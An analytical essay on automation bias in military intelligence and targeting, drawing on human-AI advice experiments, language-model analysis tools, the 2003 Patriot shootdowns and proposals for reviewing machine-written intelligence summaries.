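Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by striking a depot because a classifier labelled a lorry "launcher". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Staff would have made this error if they relied on Maven to flag outdated data before the Minab school strike. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

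*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft. Participants learned to distinguish them by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

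People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, these rates include changes that corrected mistakes as well as changes that introduced them. Taking advice was often reasonable, since participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing.

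In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Average practice score** | 77% | 52% |
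| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of trials with wrong advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their analysis includes 516 trials, almost all of the roughly 524 in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). It therefore probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. If so, the last row greatly overstates distrust of AI, and the rows above it understate how often people gave up a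 right answer because of wrong advice.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had a record of extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-founded trust. But it could be a weakness against a deceiver, because a classifier that passed every test may still mistake a convincing dummy for a real launcher.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military today. The experiment does not prove that training made the difference, because the cadets were also better at the task and took the test three years later. It also did not test errors of omission. Every participant answered before hearing the advice, whereas an analyst who opens a machine-written summary sees the machine's answer first. Answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, according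 to research cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

### People working with language models

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) had 30 people analyse the 2017 nerve gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria from 50 news articles. Some had a language-model tool that searched the articles, answered questions with references and wrote summaries. In the articles, Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of gas. Under time pressure, the people with the tool produced better assessments and probability estimates closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources than the people without it. This is good evidence that such a tool can help an analyst, though the sample was small and the experiment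 did not measure how often people caught the tool's mistakes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Such a reviewer is only about 1.3 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one (0.77 / 0.61). If a machine's claim starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true, the reviewer's approval raises that to 56 per cent. The questions were hard, however. Without help, people correctly answered only 19 per cent of those that the AI got wrong, so many of them had little chance of spotting the error.

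### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

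The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The battery had sent the Tornado an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and received no reply. The computer's criteria for labelling something a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply, so anyone who took the silence as confirmation of the label was counting it twice. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

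Another Patriot later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army, counts 11 engagements by American Patriots during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was therefore the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

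The two mistaken shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the engagements. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights at 41,000. That is one mistaken shootdown per 20,500 flights, a rate that might look excellent in a test.

Hawley names automation bias as a cause, but traces it to decisions that others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never included this information. Instead, the Patriot community stressed "trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

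The British inquiry's findings suggest which changes might have saved the Tornado:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| **Waiting before firing** | The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed |
| **A connection to the wider air picture** | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| **The missing challenge codes** | A shootdown would have been less likely |
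| **Criteria based on Iraq's known weapons** | The computer might not have labelled the Tornado a missile |

A second officer looking at the same screen would probably have approved the shot too, because nothing on it contradicted the label. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system. That would help only if they also had better information, and the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Waiting was also risky, since a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar.

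### What a reviewer needs to see

In the depot example, the language model wrote, "Human and imagery reporting indicate three launchers at the depot." A reviewer who sees only that sentence is in much the same position as the Patriot crew. The next table lists the other information the reviewer would need, with invented examples of what it might reveal.

| What the reviewer needs | What the summary shows | What it might reveal |
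|---|---|---|
| **Provenance** | "Human and imagery reporting" | All the human reporting comes from one clerk, and the image analyst had read his report |
| **The original report** | A link at best | The clerk did not see the launchers himself but heard about them from a colleague |
| **Dissenting sources** | Nothing | A driver who delivers to the depot saw only lorries |
| **Confidence split by source** | The word "indicate", or one overall score | Most of the confidence rests on the photograph |

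The earlier calculations for the clerk and the satellite photograph can fill in the last row. The claim had a 49 per cent chance of being true with both sources, 31 per cent without the clerk, 19 per cent without the photograph, and about 22 per cent if one opponent controlled both. A reviewer who sees all four numbers, rather than only the 49 per cent, knows that it matters most to check whether the photograph shows a dummy.

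American intelligence standards require analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, examines whether AI can meet such standards. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* still lists as a research question how to verify that machine-written summaries can be traced to their sources. The tool that Nitzl and colleagues tested shortens texts to between a third and a half of their length and links to the full versions. With other settings, its summaries added too much from the model's training data, so a reviewer may find details in a summary that no source reported.

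Reviewers seem to benefit more from seeing evidence than from seeing an AI's verdict on it. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. People relied too much on an AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only search results and selected quotations helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to another AI's predictions did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the predictions.

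Jain and colleagues also let the AI decide the easier cases alone. People judged only the 280 of the 1,918 sentences on which it was least confident. The AI got 60.5 per cent of those right, while a majority vote of unaided people got 71.3 per cent right. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy from the AI's 87.7 per cent to 89.3, and giving people the evidence raised it to 91.3. The extra benefit from the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and by then the kinds of help that most steered people toward an answer had become harmful.

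An intelligence service could not safely copy this division of labour. A good dummy launcher can get a high confidence score, so reviewers who are shown only low-confidence cases might never see it.

### Proposals for better review

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in a CIA journal in June 2026, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University proposes new rules for analysts who use AI. Two months later, Anthony Pfaff (2026) argued in a US Army War College commentary, *From Reliability to Fit*, for judging the whole team of people, software and data by its "fit" with the situation. The next table compares their ideas with recommendations from two policy institutes, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

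| Proposal | Main recommendations | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debora Pfaff | Mark what AI contributed and record the prompts; protect dissent; use several models; train analysts; audit mistakes | A label does not show whether the source lied |
| Anthony Pfaff | Measure how well the team represents the situation, explains it and adapts | A deceiver can supply misleading feedback |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways, IAPS | Name one accountable person for each engagement; review every AI-generated target at each stage; keep logs and readable reasoning; improve testing and training | Careful review takes time |
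| Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, CSET | Give the systems access to more data; copy what works in experienced units; use the systems in real operations | More data can bring in more false data |

Debora Pfaff's proposal to record prompts could expose leading questions. Her audits would help an intelligence service learn from mistakes it has already discovered. Using several models would add little if they all read the same false report.

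Anthony Pfaff argues that reliable systems can be the most dangerous, because people stop paying attention. If one summary in 1,000 contains a serious error and a reviewer reads 20 a day, he will see an error about once every 50 working days. Pfaff suggests treating surprising information as a reason to form and test explanations. In his monograph, he imagines armoured vehicles spaced too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. Soldiers suspect a feint or a hidden high-value asset, and search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation.

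He is less convincing when he compares a good military system to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. An army that strikes the wrong building may kill the people inside, which is a more serious failure than a predator going hungry for a while. He also writes that operators can check a classifier by looking at the sensor data themselves, but that would not expose a dummy that fools people too.

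The IAPS proposal would do most to slow a bad decision, but it would require many more staff. At the rate of 342 strikes a day in the war against Iran, half an hour of careful review at each of three stages would take 513 hours of work a day, or 64 people on eight-hour shifts. That is three times the size of the 20-person targeting team whose efficiency CSET praises. The extra staff may still be justified, but they would offset some of the savings that make these systems attractive. The readable reasoning that IAPS wants would help only if reviewers act on it and if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In the experiment with impossible statistics, a model labeled a figure suspicious and then largely adopted it anyway.

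CSET's proposal aims mainly at speed and flexibility, but connecting more databases could also prevent errors like the missed note about the Minab school. These connections would also let a fabricator's report spread faster, so they need provenance records.

Neither Debora Pfaff's article nor the IAPS memo reports a test of its recommendations, and Anthony Pfaff's commentary gives no results for his measures. CSET's main evidence is about staffing rather than accuracy. An intelligence service could collect some of the missing evidence by adding reports known to be false to reviewers' work during exercises and comparing how many they catch when using different displays.

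### The cost of too much suspicion

Reviewers can also reject correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own.

Even when nobody believes the fakes, fear of them can lead a service to dismiss a true warning. If that happens, its opponent gains as much as it would from a successful lie. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

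If 50 of 1,000 reports were lies, and reviewers rejected 39 per cent of the lies and 23 per cent of the true reports, they would catch about 20 lies and dismiss about 219 true reports, or 11 for every lie caught. Those are the rates at which people rejected wrong and right suggestions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. If a scare about fakes then made reviewers reject another ten per cent of each kind of report, they would catch five more lies and dismiss 95 more true reports, even if the opponent had planted nothing new.

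A service can delay doubtful reports for checking instead of rejecting them. If the check catches every lie, delaying a group of reports is worthwhile when:

harm from acting on a lie / harm from delaying a true report > number of true reports / number of lies

With 50 lies among 1,000 reports, the right-hand side is 950 / 50, or 19, so delaying everything makes sense only if acting on a lie does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a true report. It easily could for a strike on a building that might be a school, but it would not for most routine reports. If one in five reports from a single unconfirmed source is a lie, the threshold for those reports falls to 4, so a service can justify holding them longer than the rest.

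The same rule applies to a warning that leaves only a minute to decide. If nine in ten "anti-radiation missile" labels were false alarms, the threshold would be 1/9, and a short wait would be worthwhile unless a delayed response to a real missile did more than nine times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew could not have weighed the risks this way, because they had not learned in training that the label could be wrong.
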